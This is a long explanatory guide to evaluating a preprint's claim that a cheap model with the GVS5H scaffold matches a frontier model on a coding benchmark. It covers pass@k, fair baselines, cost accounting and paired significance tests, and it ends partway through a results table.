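# How to check a preprint's claim that a cheap model setup matches a frontier model on a coding benchmark

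## The claim and what it assumes

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems with a grader, a program that runs each submitted answer and marks it right or wrong. Companies publish benchmark scores when they launch a large language model, and customers look at them when deciding what to buy. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 corporate chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of that choice.

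Frontier models, the most capable ones available at the time, usually get the top scores on coding benchmarks, but they tend to be expensive to run. Reports that a small or cheap model with extra software matches a frontier model for a fraction of the price therefore reliably get attention. They often appear first in a preprint, a paper that its authors post publicly before peer review or without it.

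In August 2026, a group at the company Persis Capital released a preprint making such a claim, *Zero-Shot Self-Orchestration with Ledger-Based Control for Improved LLM Coding Performance* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026). It describes GVS5H, software that splits a programming problem into small jobs and calls the same model repeatedly to do them. The September revision reports that the cheap model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, run with GVS5H, solved 93.0% of 100 hard problems, against 90.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 9% of the cost. The group also released its code, the stored answers and the logs, which makes this a good claim to examine.

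### Contest problems and repository repairs

Coding benchmarks come mainly in two kinds. One uses problems from programming contests, and its best-known example is LiveCodeBench. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) takes its problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, websites that hold regular contests. The solver gets a written problem and a few sample inputs with their correct outputs, called the public tests, and has to write a complete program. The score depends on hidden tests, which the solver never sees, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all of them. LiveCodeBench has over 18 tests per problem on average, including some very large inputs that catch programs whose method is right but too slow.

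Jain and colleagues also sorted the problems into easy, medium and hard using the contest sites' own ratings. They recorded each problem's contest date so that a tester can restrict the comparison to problems newer than a model's training data. Their paper covers 612 problems from May 2023 to August 2024, and later releases added more.

The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems solved when the grader sees one final answer per problem. Testers often generate several answers and average the results (Jain and colleagues used ten), which makes the score less noisy without changing what it measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, even if nobody could tell which. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, then pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem half the time therefore has a pass@5 of about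 97% on it, but this is little help to a user who can't tell which of the five programs is correct. Software that writes many drafts can still report a valid pass@1 if it chooses one final answer without using the hidden tests.

The other kind of benchmark uses repairs to real software. SWE-bench, from 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or change request that the project's developers have since resolved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model receives the issue's text and the project's code from before the fix, and must change that code. One set of hidden tests fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Another set already passes on the old code and should still pass afterward, to check that the change broke nothing else.

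Many of the original tasks were vague or had tests that rejected good fixes. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators therefore had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500 as a smaller set called SWE-bench Verified. But *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 of those 500 need only one or two changed lines. The paper's own benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, 18 of them private company codebases, and its reference solutions average 107 lines across about four files.

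Both sets have become less useful. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores because of faulty tests and signs that models had seen the answers in training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best scores on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An audit then found about 30% of those tasks broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, according to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

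### Tokens, prices and scaffolds

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Providers publish a list price per million tokens, with a higher rate for output (what the model writes) than for input (what it reads). Gao and colleagues used list prices of $10 for input and $50 for output for Claude Fable 5, and $0.15 and $0.47 for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, so an output token from the frontier model costs about a hundred times as much.

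The ratio of the bills can differ from that ratio because some models write far more output than others. Many models reason at length before they answer, and providers bill the reasoning as output. On the same 100 problems, with one request per problem, the small model Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 7.4 million output tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra wrote under 0.3 million and solved more of the problems. Testers also set an output cap, which is the most tokens a model may write in one call, including reasoning. A model that reaches the cap while still reasoning may return no program.

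The simplest way to use a model is a single call, with no retries or feedback. Most practical coding tools instead use a scaffold (other authors often say "harness"), which is software that plans, calls the model repeatedly, runs tools and picks an answer. A benchmark score applies to the whole setup, which includes the model, its scaffold, reasoning-effort setting and limits. When Deng and colleagues tried two popular scaffolds on SWE-Bench Pro, one of them, Agentless, had trouble with edits that span several files and gave low scores, so they reported results from the other, SWE-Agent.

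SWE-bench has two comparisons. Its full leaderboard accepts any system, from a plain loop to a scaffold that makes several attempts and reviews them. To compare the models themselves, the maintainers run every model in the same minimal scaffold, which provides only a command line. They warn that even these results are not necessarily comparable between versions 1 and 2 of the scaffold, because version 2 changed how models issue commands.

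### The GVS5H experiment

GVS5H is a scaffold in which a single model fills the manager and worker roles. Each role is a fresh instance of that model with a short, generic prompt and no memory of earlier calls. Information passes between calls through shared files: a plan, a task list, accumulating notes and the best program so far.

In each run, the manager reads one problem and writes the plan, and a brainstorming call adds ideas to the notes. In each round of the loop that follows, the manager looks at the files, revises the task list and starts a worker on the most valuable next task. A verifier then runs the resulting program on the public tests, whose results are the only outside information the loop receives. The loop ends when the manager judges the problem solved or after ten rounds, and one final program goes to the grader. "Zero-shot" in the preprint's title means that Gao and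 colleagues did not train the model to coordinate and gave it no worked examples of how to divide up a problem.

Gao and colleagues read the transcripts to see why a model might do better when it passes work between its own calls through files. They point to shorter calls, which hit the output cap less often, and to the splitting of hard problems into parts. In one case, Qwen3.8-27B used all 250,000 permitted tokens in a single call on edge cases and never wrote a program, although its reasoning had already reached a workable formulation. Under GVS5H, the same model wrote that formulation into the plan file and a worker turned it into code, in a total of five calls. The scaffold can also make results worse. On another problem, a brainstorming call to Qwen3.6-35B rejected the optimisation that had worked in the single call, and the run moved to a slower plan that contained a bug.

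The test set, LCB-100, is the 100 most recent hard problems in the sixth release of LiveCodeBench, so one percentage point is one problem. The main results are averages over five complete passes through the set, with reasoning switched on and an output cap of 128,000 tokens per call:

| Model | Single call, % solved | With GVS5H, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84.2 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8 | 92.4 |
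| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 80.8 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 70.4 | 81.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.4 | not run |

Gao and colleagues ran Fable 5 only as a single call because of its cost, so the headline claim compares a cheap model with the scaffold to an expensive model without it. The experiment was designed to measure what the scaffold adds to a given model, which readers can see by comparing results within a row of the table.

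### Who has checked a preprint

The GVS5H preprint is on arXiv. People submitting to a subject category for the first time generally need an endorsement from an established author there, but the endorser does not have to read the paper closely or confirm that it is right. Volunteer moderators then check whether the paper is in the proper category and likely to interest researchers, and they can reject work that is unoriginal, sloppy in form or plainly falsified. In *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv says that moderators "are not referees" and that a typical day may mean ten papers in about ten minutes. If a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and arXiv posts it.

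Rising submissions also make it harder to spend a minute on each paper. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, counts 40,363 submissions to arXiv in September 2026, about twice the number two years earlier, and links part of the rise to AI tools. On 1 October arXiv began limiting each author to two new submissions a month, but it still received a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). arXiv can also now suspend an author for a year over unchecked AI output, such as invented references or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers, as CERN Courier (2026) reported in July. These rules may keep out a lot of junk, but a paper can comply with them whether or not its 93.0% figure is correct.

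Peer review is more thorough, and a good referee might object to a missing baseline or a weak statistical test. But finding most of the other problems with a benchmark score requires material outside the manuscript: the grader's code, the answer keys, the training data, the bills, and the trajectories (full records of what a model wrote, ran and read during a task). Referees seldom have time to check all of this, and they can't get some of it.

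Acceptance by a journal or conference is some reason to trust a paper's reasoning, but a much weaker reason to trust its scores. LiveCodeBench passed peer review at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and its paper describes keyword filters for removing problems that accept several correct answers. Gao and colleagues still found four such problems among their 100, along with a bug in the grader, by inspecting transcripts. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 suspect problems, which no conference asks of its referees.

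### From two scores to a conclusion

Gao and colleagues conclude that in many cases "the orchestration is a cost-effective substitute for model scale", but note that some of their configurations showed no gain or got worse. A hurried reader will simplify this to the claim that a cheap setup matches a frontier model. Inferring that claim from 93.0%, 90.4% and 9% requires seven premises. Whether the setup is cheap depends mostly on the bill, and whether it matches the frontier model depends on nearly everything else, so one part of the claim can fail while the other holds.

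1. Equal conditions: both models worked on the same problems with comparable tools, attempts, reasoning effort and limits, or else the claim states openly where these differed.
2. A real tie: the scores are close enough, and measured precisely enough, to rule out a gap that a user would care about.
3. A correct grader: the program that runs the hidden tests accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, whichever model wrote them.
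4. No contamination: the benchmark's problems and solutions were not in either model's training data.
5. No answer leak: neither model could find the solution in the task materials or online while it was working.
6. A complete bill: the reported cost includes every call, retry and reasoning token on both sides, at prices that a buyer would really pay.
7. A repeatable result: other people who run the same setups get about the same scores at about the same cost.

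## Whether the two sides were tested under the same conditions

Two scores are comparable if both setups worked under the same conditions, or if the claim names every difference. Full equality is rare, and often nobody wants it, since the point of a scaffold is to give a model something that a single call lacks. But a reader can still go down a short list and fill in what each side had:

- attempts: how many programs the setup could draft per problem, and what picked the final one
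- test feedback: whether it could run its drafts on tests and see the results
- tools, such as a command line or web access
- the output cap, both per call and summed over all calls
- the reasoning-effort setting
- the scaffold and its version

The entries for the rival are often blank, usually because someone copied its score from a leaderboard.

A single difference in test conditions can decide the result. Gao and colleagues ran Kimi-K3, a large open-weight model, with and without an earlier version of the GVS5H scaffold, once per condition. With reasoning off, the scaffold raised the model's score from 33% to 76%. With reasoning on, the model scored 86% both with and without the scaffold. A preprint that included only the reasoning-off results could truthfully report a 43-point gain, but people who use the model with reasoning on would see no gain.

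The two sides can't always be given equal limits. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, caps output at 16,384 tokens for models without reasoning and at the developer's maximum for reasoning models, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. I think readers can accept different limits too, as long as they come from one public rule that doesn't favour either side.

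### Several drafts, one answer

The number of attempts causes the most confusion, partly because pass@k looks so much like pass@1. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k requires the true solve rate p, which nobody knows. A tester has n stored answers to a problem, c of them correct, and the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn at random from the stored ones are all wrong.

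Suppose a model tries a problem five times and gets it right twice. Its pass@1 is 2/5, or 40%. There are ten ways to pick two of the five answers, and three of them pick two wrong ones, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. The simpler formula gives 1 − 0.6², or 64%. Its estimates are too low on average, whereas the formula with C(n, k) is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero.

The 70% is the chance that at least one of two drafts is correct, but the user still has to pick one. Suppose the setup picks with the public tests, which every correct program and half of the wrong ones pass. Both drafts are correct 10% of the time. Exactly one is correct 60% of the time. In half of those cases the wrong draft fails the tests, and in the other half both pass and the setup picks at random, so it picks the correct draft three times in four. It therefore returns a correct program 10% + 60% × 3/4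 = 55% of the time. The same five stored answers give 40% for a single call, 55% for best-of-two with this selection rule, and 70% for pass@2.

The gap between the last two can be very large. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculates the chance of success as the chance that a correct candidate exists, multiplied by the chance that the setup then selects it. The small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually produced at least one correct answer to 98% of a set of competition maths problems, but the accuracy of its most common answer stayed near 43%.

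Iyengar's data also show why pass@k should be calculated from the results for each problem. The model's average success rate across problems was 27% per try. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The solve rates measured for individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems and extra tries on those rarely helped.

### ATLAS against Claude Sonnet

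In March 2026, a project called ATLAS got a lot of attention for a comparison in which the two sides had unequal numbers of attempts. Its developer ran a compressed copy of Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, on one consumer graphics card. The project's README, *A.T.L.A.S* (2026), gives a LiveCodeBench score of 74.6%, next to 71.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The project reached the front page of the forum Hacker News on 26 March. Its current GitHub page, *Adaptive Test-time Learning and Autonomous Specialization*, lists the coverage that followed, including an article titled "A $500 GPU Just Outscored Claude Sonnet on Coding Benchmarks".

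ATLAS first has the language model plan from the constraints in the problem, then generates up to three varied candidate programs, scores them with a small learned model and runs them in a sandbox. If none passes, the language model writes its own test cases and repairs the program in a loop. ATLAS submits one program per problem to the grader.

The developer also measured the effect of the pipeline's parts separately. Without the pipeline, Qwen3-14B scored 54.9%. Planning and varied candidates raised the score to 67.3%, the learned scorer added nothing, and the repair stage raised it to 74.6%. In *The $500 GPU That 'Beat' Sonnet*, Bob (2026) treats the 54.9% as a single-attempt score, which puts the model 16.5 points behind Sonnet when each gets one try.

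The developer disclosed all of this. The README labels the score "pass@1-v(k=3)" rather than pass@1, and the note under the table begins "Not an apples-to-apples comparison." The developer was slightly too critical of the metric, which counts as an ordinary pass@1 if the hidden tests play no part in choosing the program. The README states that the model never sees the answer key during repair, but it doesn't make clear which tests are used to determine that a candidate has failed and needs repair. If the hidden tests are used for that, the score is closer to pass@k.

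The two scores also come from different problem sets. ATLAS ran on 599 LiveCodeBench problems, while the rivals' scores in the README come from Artificial Analysis, which used 315. Changing the problem set can easily shift a score by more than the 3.2 points between ATLAS and Sonnet. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* reports 60.79% for the same Qwen3-14B in single attempts on LiveCodeBench problems from a different date range. That is almost six points above the ATLAS baseline, though other settings may differ too.

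It is also unclear whether Sonnet could reason before answering. The README gives temperature 0 (the least random setting) for all the rivals. Artificial Analysis's current rules assign that setting to models without reasoning, but the rivals include reasoning models such as "GPT-5 (high)".

The comparison within ATLAS is still valid because it used the same model on the same 599 problems, and the pipeline raised the score by almost 20 points. That's a good result for one student with one graphics card, but it doesn't show that the setup beats Sonnet. The same table lists DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoning at 86.2% in a single attempt, at a lower estimated cost than ATLAS.

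### What GVS5H held equal

Gao and colleagues matched the test conditions much more closely. They ran both sides themselves on the same 100 problems, with the same grader, the same output cap per call and five passes each. They also disclosed the remaining differences. The most important are test feedback, the missing scaffold run and reasoning effort.

Only the managed runs got test feedback. If a program fails a public test, the manager gets the first failing case, and the loop has to continue even if the manager had marked the problem solved. The scaffold can run the public tests for 73 of the 100 problems. The other 27 come from LeetCode, and their public tests are in a format it can't run. A model in a single call can read the sample cases in the problem text but can't run any code.

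Feedback probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The earlier version of GVS5H had no public-test step, and it still raised Anthropic's Opus 5 from 88% to 95% and Qwen3.6-35B from 26% to 44% with reasoning on. These results are weak evidence about Qwen3.8-Flash-Next because they come from single passes on other models. A better check would compare that model's gain on the 73 problems with feedback to its gain on the 27 without. Similar gains would suggest that planning and note-taking account for most of the improvement, although the two groups come from different contest sites and may differ in how much room they leave for improvement.

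Fable 5 was never run with the scaffold, so its potential gain is unknown. Opus 5 gained seven points, which suggests that a frontier model can benefit too, but Kimi-K3 gained nothing, so Fable 5 might not have improved. Even a single pass with Fable 5 would have been informative, and it would have cost roughly $130 to $275, given that GVS5H multiplied the other models' costs by between 2.1 and 4.5.

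Reasoning effort differed because the providers offer different controls. Fable 5 ran at "high", its default. The Qwen models had no effort limit and could reason until they hit the output cap. The cap per call was the same for every model, but a managed run of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next made about six calls per problem, each with its own cap. Over a full pass, it wrote about ten times as many tokens as Fable 5.

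The cap and the providers' safety filters also affected the two sides differently. Fable 5 returned no program in nine of its 500 runs, including six where it refused for safety reasons. It scores 90.4% over all 500 runs and 92.1% over those that returned a program, which would cut the lead of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with GVS5H from 2.6 points to 0.9. The 90.4% is the right number for a buyer, since refusals are part of the product, but 92.1% is probably a better measure of programming ability.

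### The missing baseline

GVS5H also lacks a simple baseline with the same budget. One pass through the benchmark with a single call to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next per problem cost $2.73, so two calls per problem would cost $5.46, close to the $5.76 cost of one managed pass. The fair baseline is therefore best-of-two, which calls the model twice, runs both programs on the public tests and submits one that passes.

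The released answers are enough to compute a best-of-two score without calling a model again. Five passes make ten possible pairs. For each pair, a reader could run both programs on the same public tests that GVS5H used, keep the first one that passes (or the first that exists, where there are no usable tests), and look up its hidden-test verdict. The score is the average of those results. A score around 92% would mean that the plan, notes and manager add very little beyond a second try, while a score around 86% would mean that they account for most of the gain.

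The averages in the preprint aren't enough to work out Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's pass@2. The model solved 421 of 500 single runs, so its pass@2 could be anywhere from about 84% to 100%, depending on how the failures are spread over the problems.

The spread between passes gives a rough guess. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a second try adds p(1 − p) to its chance of having a correct answer. But p(1 − p) is also the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. So if results on different problems are independent, the number of extra problems that a second try should add over the whole set equals the variance of the score from pass to pass. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next the standard deviation is about 1.5 problems and the variance about 2, which puts pass@2 near 86%. Applied to all five models, the arithmetic gives:

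| Model | Single call, % | Rough pass@2, % | With GVS5H, % | Single calls for the price of one managed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84.2 | 86 | 93.0 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8 | 84 | 92.4 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.4 | 93 | 92.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 80.8 | 81 | 88.0 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 70.4 | 84 | 81.2 | 3.7 |

Five passes give a poor estimate of variance, so no row is very reliable. If the true pass@2 of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next were 93%, a spread as small as the observed one would still occur about one time in ten. Pass@2 is also an upper limit, and using public tests to choose between two answers would usually score below it. Still, the estimate favours GVS5H on its headline model. It is much less favourable on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-5.6-Luna, where two plain calls might do about as well for around half the price.

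A second useful baseline would be a plain retry loop, with no manager or notes, that shows the model the public test it failed and prompts it again. This would need new runs, but it would separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the manager and notes.

### Studies that equalise the budget

Gao and colleagues say they did not attempt an equal-token comparison. Other researchers have attempted one, but mostly on short-answer questions rather than code.

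*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared a simple prompting method with more elaborate ones on the same budget. It tested seven strategies, with at most 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question in the main tests. The simple method asks the model to reason step by step many times and takes the most common answer. The elaborate methods included a debate among six copies of a model over three rounds (18 queries) and Reflexion, in which a model criticises its own answer and tries again (up to 19 queries). The simple method regularly beat both on four of the five main datasets and did about as well on the fifth. In the debates, the copies' answers became more alike with each round, so they could settle on a shared mistake.

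One exception was Tree-of-Thoughts, which has a model explore and prune partial solutions. With GPT-4, it clearly beat the vote on a number puzzle even at equal cost, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 it lost badly. So extra structure can be worth the tokens it uses, but that may depend on the model.

These models are old, but Wang and colleagues' rule still holds up. A method counts as effective only if it beats a baseline with an equivalent budget. For code, the baseline should select programs with tests rather than by a vote on their text, because two correct programs rarely match word for word.

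Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, ran a newer version of this experiment. They used four models and two sets of questions that require several facts in sequence. A single call competed with five designs that divide the work among several calls, at total reasoning budgets from 100 to 10,000 tokens. The closest design to GVS5H is the sequential one, where a planner breaks up the question, workers take the steps in order and a last call combines the results. Average accuracy was:

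| Reasoning budget, tokens | Single call, % | Sequential, % | Debate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

Tran and Kiela gave the designs equal token caps but did not equalize the number of tokens they wrote. With a cap of 100 tokens, the models barely reasoned. From 1,000 tokens up, the single call beat the sequential design by about four points, while debate nearly caught up with the single call at the largest budget. The single calls also wrote fewer tokens, so the sequential and debate designs lost despite using more.

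They also give a theoretical reason. Let C be the full input to a single call, M the messages passed from one call to another, and Y the correct answer. Since M is derived from C, it can't contain more information about Y than C does (I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)), so an ideal model given C does at least as well as an ideal model given M. This applies directly to GVS5H, which limits the plan to 4,000 characters and the notes to 8,000.

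But real models are not ideal readers, so GVS5H could still have an advantage in practice. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the single call still did better, but at 70% the sequential design won. Gao and colleagues describe a similar problem that arose naturally. Eight of Qwen3.8-27B's single calls became unstable and used up 250,000 tokens without producing a program, and one of them repeated the same phrase 7,743 times. A model in that state would probably benefit from a fresh start with a short summary. Dividing the work may well help on hard programming problems that involve very long reasoning, but confirming this would require an equal-budget run on code.

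### How far weak tests can carry a cheap model

If two drafts help, why not a thousand? The answer depends on the tests that choose among them.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied two sets of short programming tasks that have both a small original test suite and a much larger extended one. They sampled at least 200 programs per task on one set and 50 on the other, selected programs that passed the original tests, and used the extended tests to judge whether those programs were correct. Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. This limits how much resampling can help, because a weak model can't catch up, however many programs it samples, if its passing programs are correct less often than a strong model's single attempts. Several models could not match GPT-4o this way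 even with unlimited tries.

They then penalized wrong programs that passed the tests, since a hidden bug can do more harm than an obvious failure. The best number of tries was often below ten, even if tries were free, because problems that need many tries tend to be hard, and a program that passes on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

Iyengar gives an exact formula for this ceiling. Let a be the chance that a draft is correct and passes the tests, and s the chance that it passes at all. If the setup picks at random among N drafts' passing programs, its success rate is

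(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

which rises toward a/s and stops there. Take a model that solves a problem 40% of the time, with tests that pass every correct program and half of the wrong ones. Then a is 0.4, s is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, and the success rate can never exceed 57%, while pass@k goes to 100%.

Iyengar also confirms that the share of wrong programs that pass the tests rises with the model's ability. This is consistent with the result from Stroebl and colleagues, who found that the share of passing programs that are wrong falls with ability. Suppose a strong model writes 90 correct and 10 wrong programs, and 5 of the wrong ones pass, while a weak model writes 30 correct and 70 wrong programs, and 14 of the wrong ones pass. The strong model's wrong programs pass more often (50% against 20%), but 5% of its passing programs are wrong, compared with 32% of the weak model's.

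GVS5H's 93.0% score comes from the hidden tests, so it already accounts for wrong programs that passed the public tests, and they don't undermine it. But such programs limit how well best-of-two could do, and they are a reason to doubt that more rounds would keep raising the score.

### Accuracy per dollar

The obvious objection is that buyers care about cost, so giving both models the same number of tokens isn't a useful comparison for them when token prices differ as widely as they do here. Gao and colleagues make this argument themselves when they ask whether the extra calls produce better solutions and whether they are more cost-effective than moving to a larger model.

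This is a good reply, and it justifies comparing a scaffolded cheap model to an expensive model without a scaffold, since a buyer can choose either. But the missing baseline matters to buyers as well as researchers, because a buyer could also choose two plain calls to the cheap model, or a different cheap model. If best-of-two scored 93% for $5.46, accuracy per dollar would be an argument against GVS5H.

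Each comparison supports a different claim:

| Comparison | Has anyone run it? | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next alone against the same model with GVS5H | Yes | The scaffold, with its extra calls and test feedback, raises this model's score |
| Best-of-two against GVS5H, same model and about the same cost | No, but the released outputs allow it | Planning and notes add more than a second try does |
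| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with GVS5H against a single call to Fable 5 | Yes | A buyer can get a similar score for less money |
| Both models with GVS5H | No | The cheap model is as capable as the frontier model |

The preprint's headline claim belongs in the third row, and whether the 2.6-point difference is reliable is a statistical question. Readers who conclude that the small model has caught up with Fable 5 are making the claim in the fourth row, which no experiment has tested.

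### Changing only the scaffold

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of scaffold matters, using 642 repository repairs from a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro. It ran three open-weight models at their highest reasoning settings in three scaffolds. Mini-swe-agent offers only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add special tools for reading, searching and editing.

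| Model | mini-swe-agent, % | Pi, % | OpenCode, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The choice of scaffold barely mattered for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, whose best and worst scaffolds were 0.9 and 1.7 points apart. For Inkling the difference was 7.5 points. Over all the runs, the scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variation in whether a run solved its task, the model for 2.7%, and the task for 32%. Most of the rest was variation between runs on the same task. The scaffold affected token use more. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent.

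These results don't contradict the large gains in GVS5H, because Dan and colleagues swapped one working scaffold for another, whereas Gao and colleagues compared a scaffold with none. Scores near 100% also leave little room for differences, so the spread might be wider on a harder benchmark. Each combination got only one counted attempt per task. Inkling is the most relevant example for a claim that a cheap model has tied a frontier model on repository repairs, because a reader who saw only its OpenCode score couldn't tell that it drops to 84.1% in Pi.

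## When a tie in scores is a real tie

A lead of 2.6 points can be luck, even when both setups run under the same conditions. Such a result can be described in three ways: the cheap setup is better, it is no worse, or the two do not differ significantly. Each claim needs different evidence, and the last is by far the weakest.

"No significant difference" means that a test failed to detect a gap, and small tests miss most gaps. If one model solves nine problems out of ten and another solves seven, the difference isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show the models are equally good. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, warns against treating two models on a leaderboard as equal because the benchmark is too small to separate them.

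A non-inferiority test checks whether the cheap setup is no worse than the frontier model by more than a chosen margin, which is the largest drop in score a user would accept for the lower price. The tester calculates a lower confidence bound on the cheap setup's score minus the frontier model's. The claim holds if that bound is above the negative of the margin, so with a margin of two points, a bound of −1 passes and a bound of −4 fails. The tester should choose the margin before seeing the results, because it's always possible to find one that fits afterward.

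"Better" is the same test with a margin of zero.

### Repeated runs and other problems

A benchmark score has two main sources of random error. A model may solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. The benchmark is also only a sample of possible problems, and a different sample would have given a different score.

If a model solves a share p of n problems in one pass, the standard error is

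√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 90% on 100 problems has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or three percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from roughly 84% to 96%.

Gao and colleagues report Fable 5's score as 90.4 ± 1.4, which looks much more precise because they calculated the ±1.4 from the spread of five passes through the same 100 problems. That leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of problems. The ±1.4 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1 problems between passes, or a variance of about 1.3. The formula above gives a variance of 8.7 for a single pass, so the choice of problems accounts for about 85% of it. Averaging five passes reduces the standard error only from 2.9 points to 2.8, and a thousand passes would leave it at 2.7. A more precise score would need more problems.

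The two kinds of error can lead to opposite conclusions about the headline result. A t-test on the pass scores alone, using the published intervals, gives a p-value of about 0.005, which is the chance of a gap at least this large if the two setups were equal. So the cheap setup almost certainly has the higher average on these 100 problems. The evidence that it would also do better on a buyer's own problems is much weaker.

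Many papers measure only run-to-run randomness. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark that has coding agents build and change 32 web applications, ran the closed models three times each, and it states that its standard deviations leave out variation from the choice of applications. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a method for cheap comparisons between two versions of a coding agent, also measures only this randomness and limits its conclusions to the fixed tasks it selected. That's fine for a developer who wants to know whether a change helped on a test suite, but it isn't enough for a general claim that one setup matches another.

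The three-point error also assumes that the problems are a random sample of the kind users care about. But many LCB-100 problems come from the same contests, and related problems provide less information than independent ones. Kotawala accounted for related questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by grouping them into the test's 14 subjects. This raised the number of unresolved gaps between neighbours in the top ten from four of nine to six.

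### Why paired comparisons are sharper

If a benchmark happens to contain unusually hard problems, both models will score lower, and much of that error cancels when a tester compares them problem by problem. Let A and B be the two models' results on a problem (1 for solved, 0 for failed). The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Strong models tend to solve the same problems, so their results have positive covariance, which reduces the variance of the difference between their scores. In 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the usual unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many problems as the paired method.

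With one run per problem, only the problems on which the models disagree affect the comparison. McNemar's test counts the problems that only one model solved and calculates how often a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. Dan and colleagues used an exact version of it to compare scaffolds on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Kimi K3 solved 6 tasks only with the Pi scaffold and 17 only with OpenCode, which gives p = 0.03. In the comparison of mini-swe-agent with Pi, the split was 20 to 10 and p was 0.10. The gaps are almost the same size, 11 tasks and 10, but the second comparison had more disagreements and therefore more noise.

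Readers need more than the two percentage scores to run this test. The preprint has to release its results for each problem, or at least the number of problems that only the cheap setup solved and the number that only the frontier model solved.

With five passes, each problem's result is a fraction rather than a one or a zero, so Gao and colleagues used a permutation test. They first took the difference between the two setups' average solve rates on each of the 100 problems. If neither setup is better, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign, so they randomly flipped the signs 200,000 times and counted how often the average gap was at least as large as the real one.

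They also used McNemar's test to compare each model with and without the GVS5H scaffold, pooling the 500 pairs of runs. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next solved the problem only with the scaffold in 49 pairs and only without it in 5, which gives a p-value of about four in ten billion. That p-value is too small, because the test treats five passes at one problem as five independent problems. The permutation test, which avoids this error, still gives a p-value below 0.000025. The scaffold's gain on this model is therefore well established, whether or not the model with the scaffold matches Fable 5.

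### What the GVS5H numbers support

These results compare each model using GVS5H with a single call to Fable 5. The first lower bound is the preprint's, with one-sided 95% confidence. The second is a rough recalculation that allows for five comparisons by using 99% confidence for each.

| Model with GVS5H | Lead over Fable 5, points | p | Lower bound | Bound corrected for five comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
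| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | +2.6 | 0.56 | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +2.0 | 0.88 | −0.8 | −2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 | 0.88 | −1.3 | −2.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | −2.4 | 0.88 | −5.8 | −7.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −9.2 | 0.0013 | −13.4 | −15.2 |

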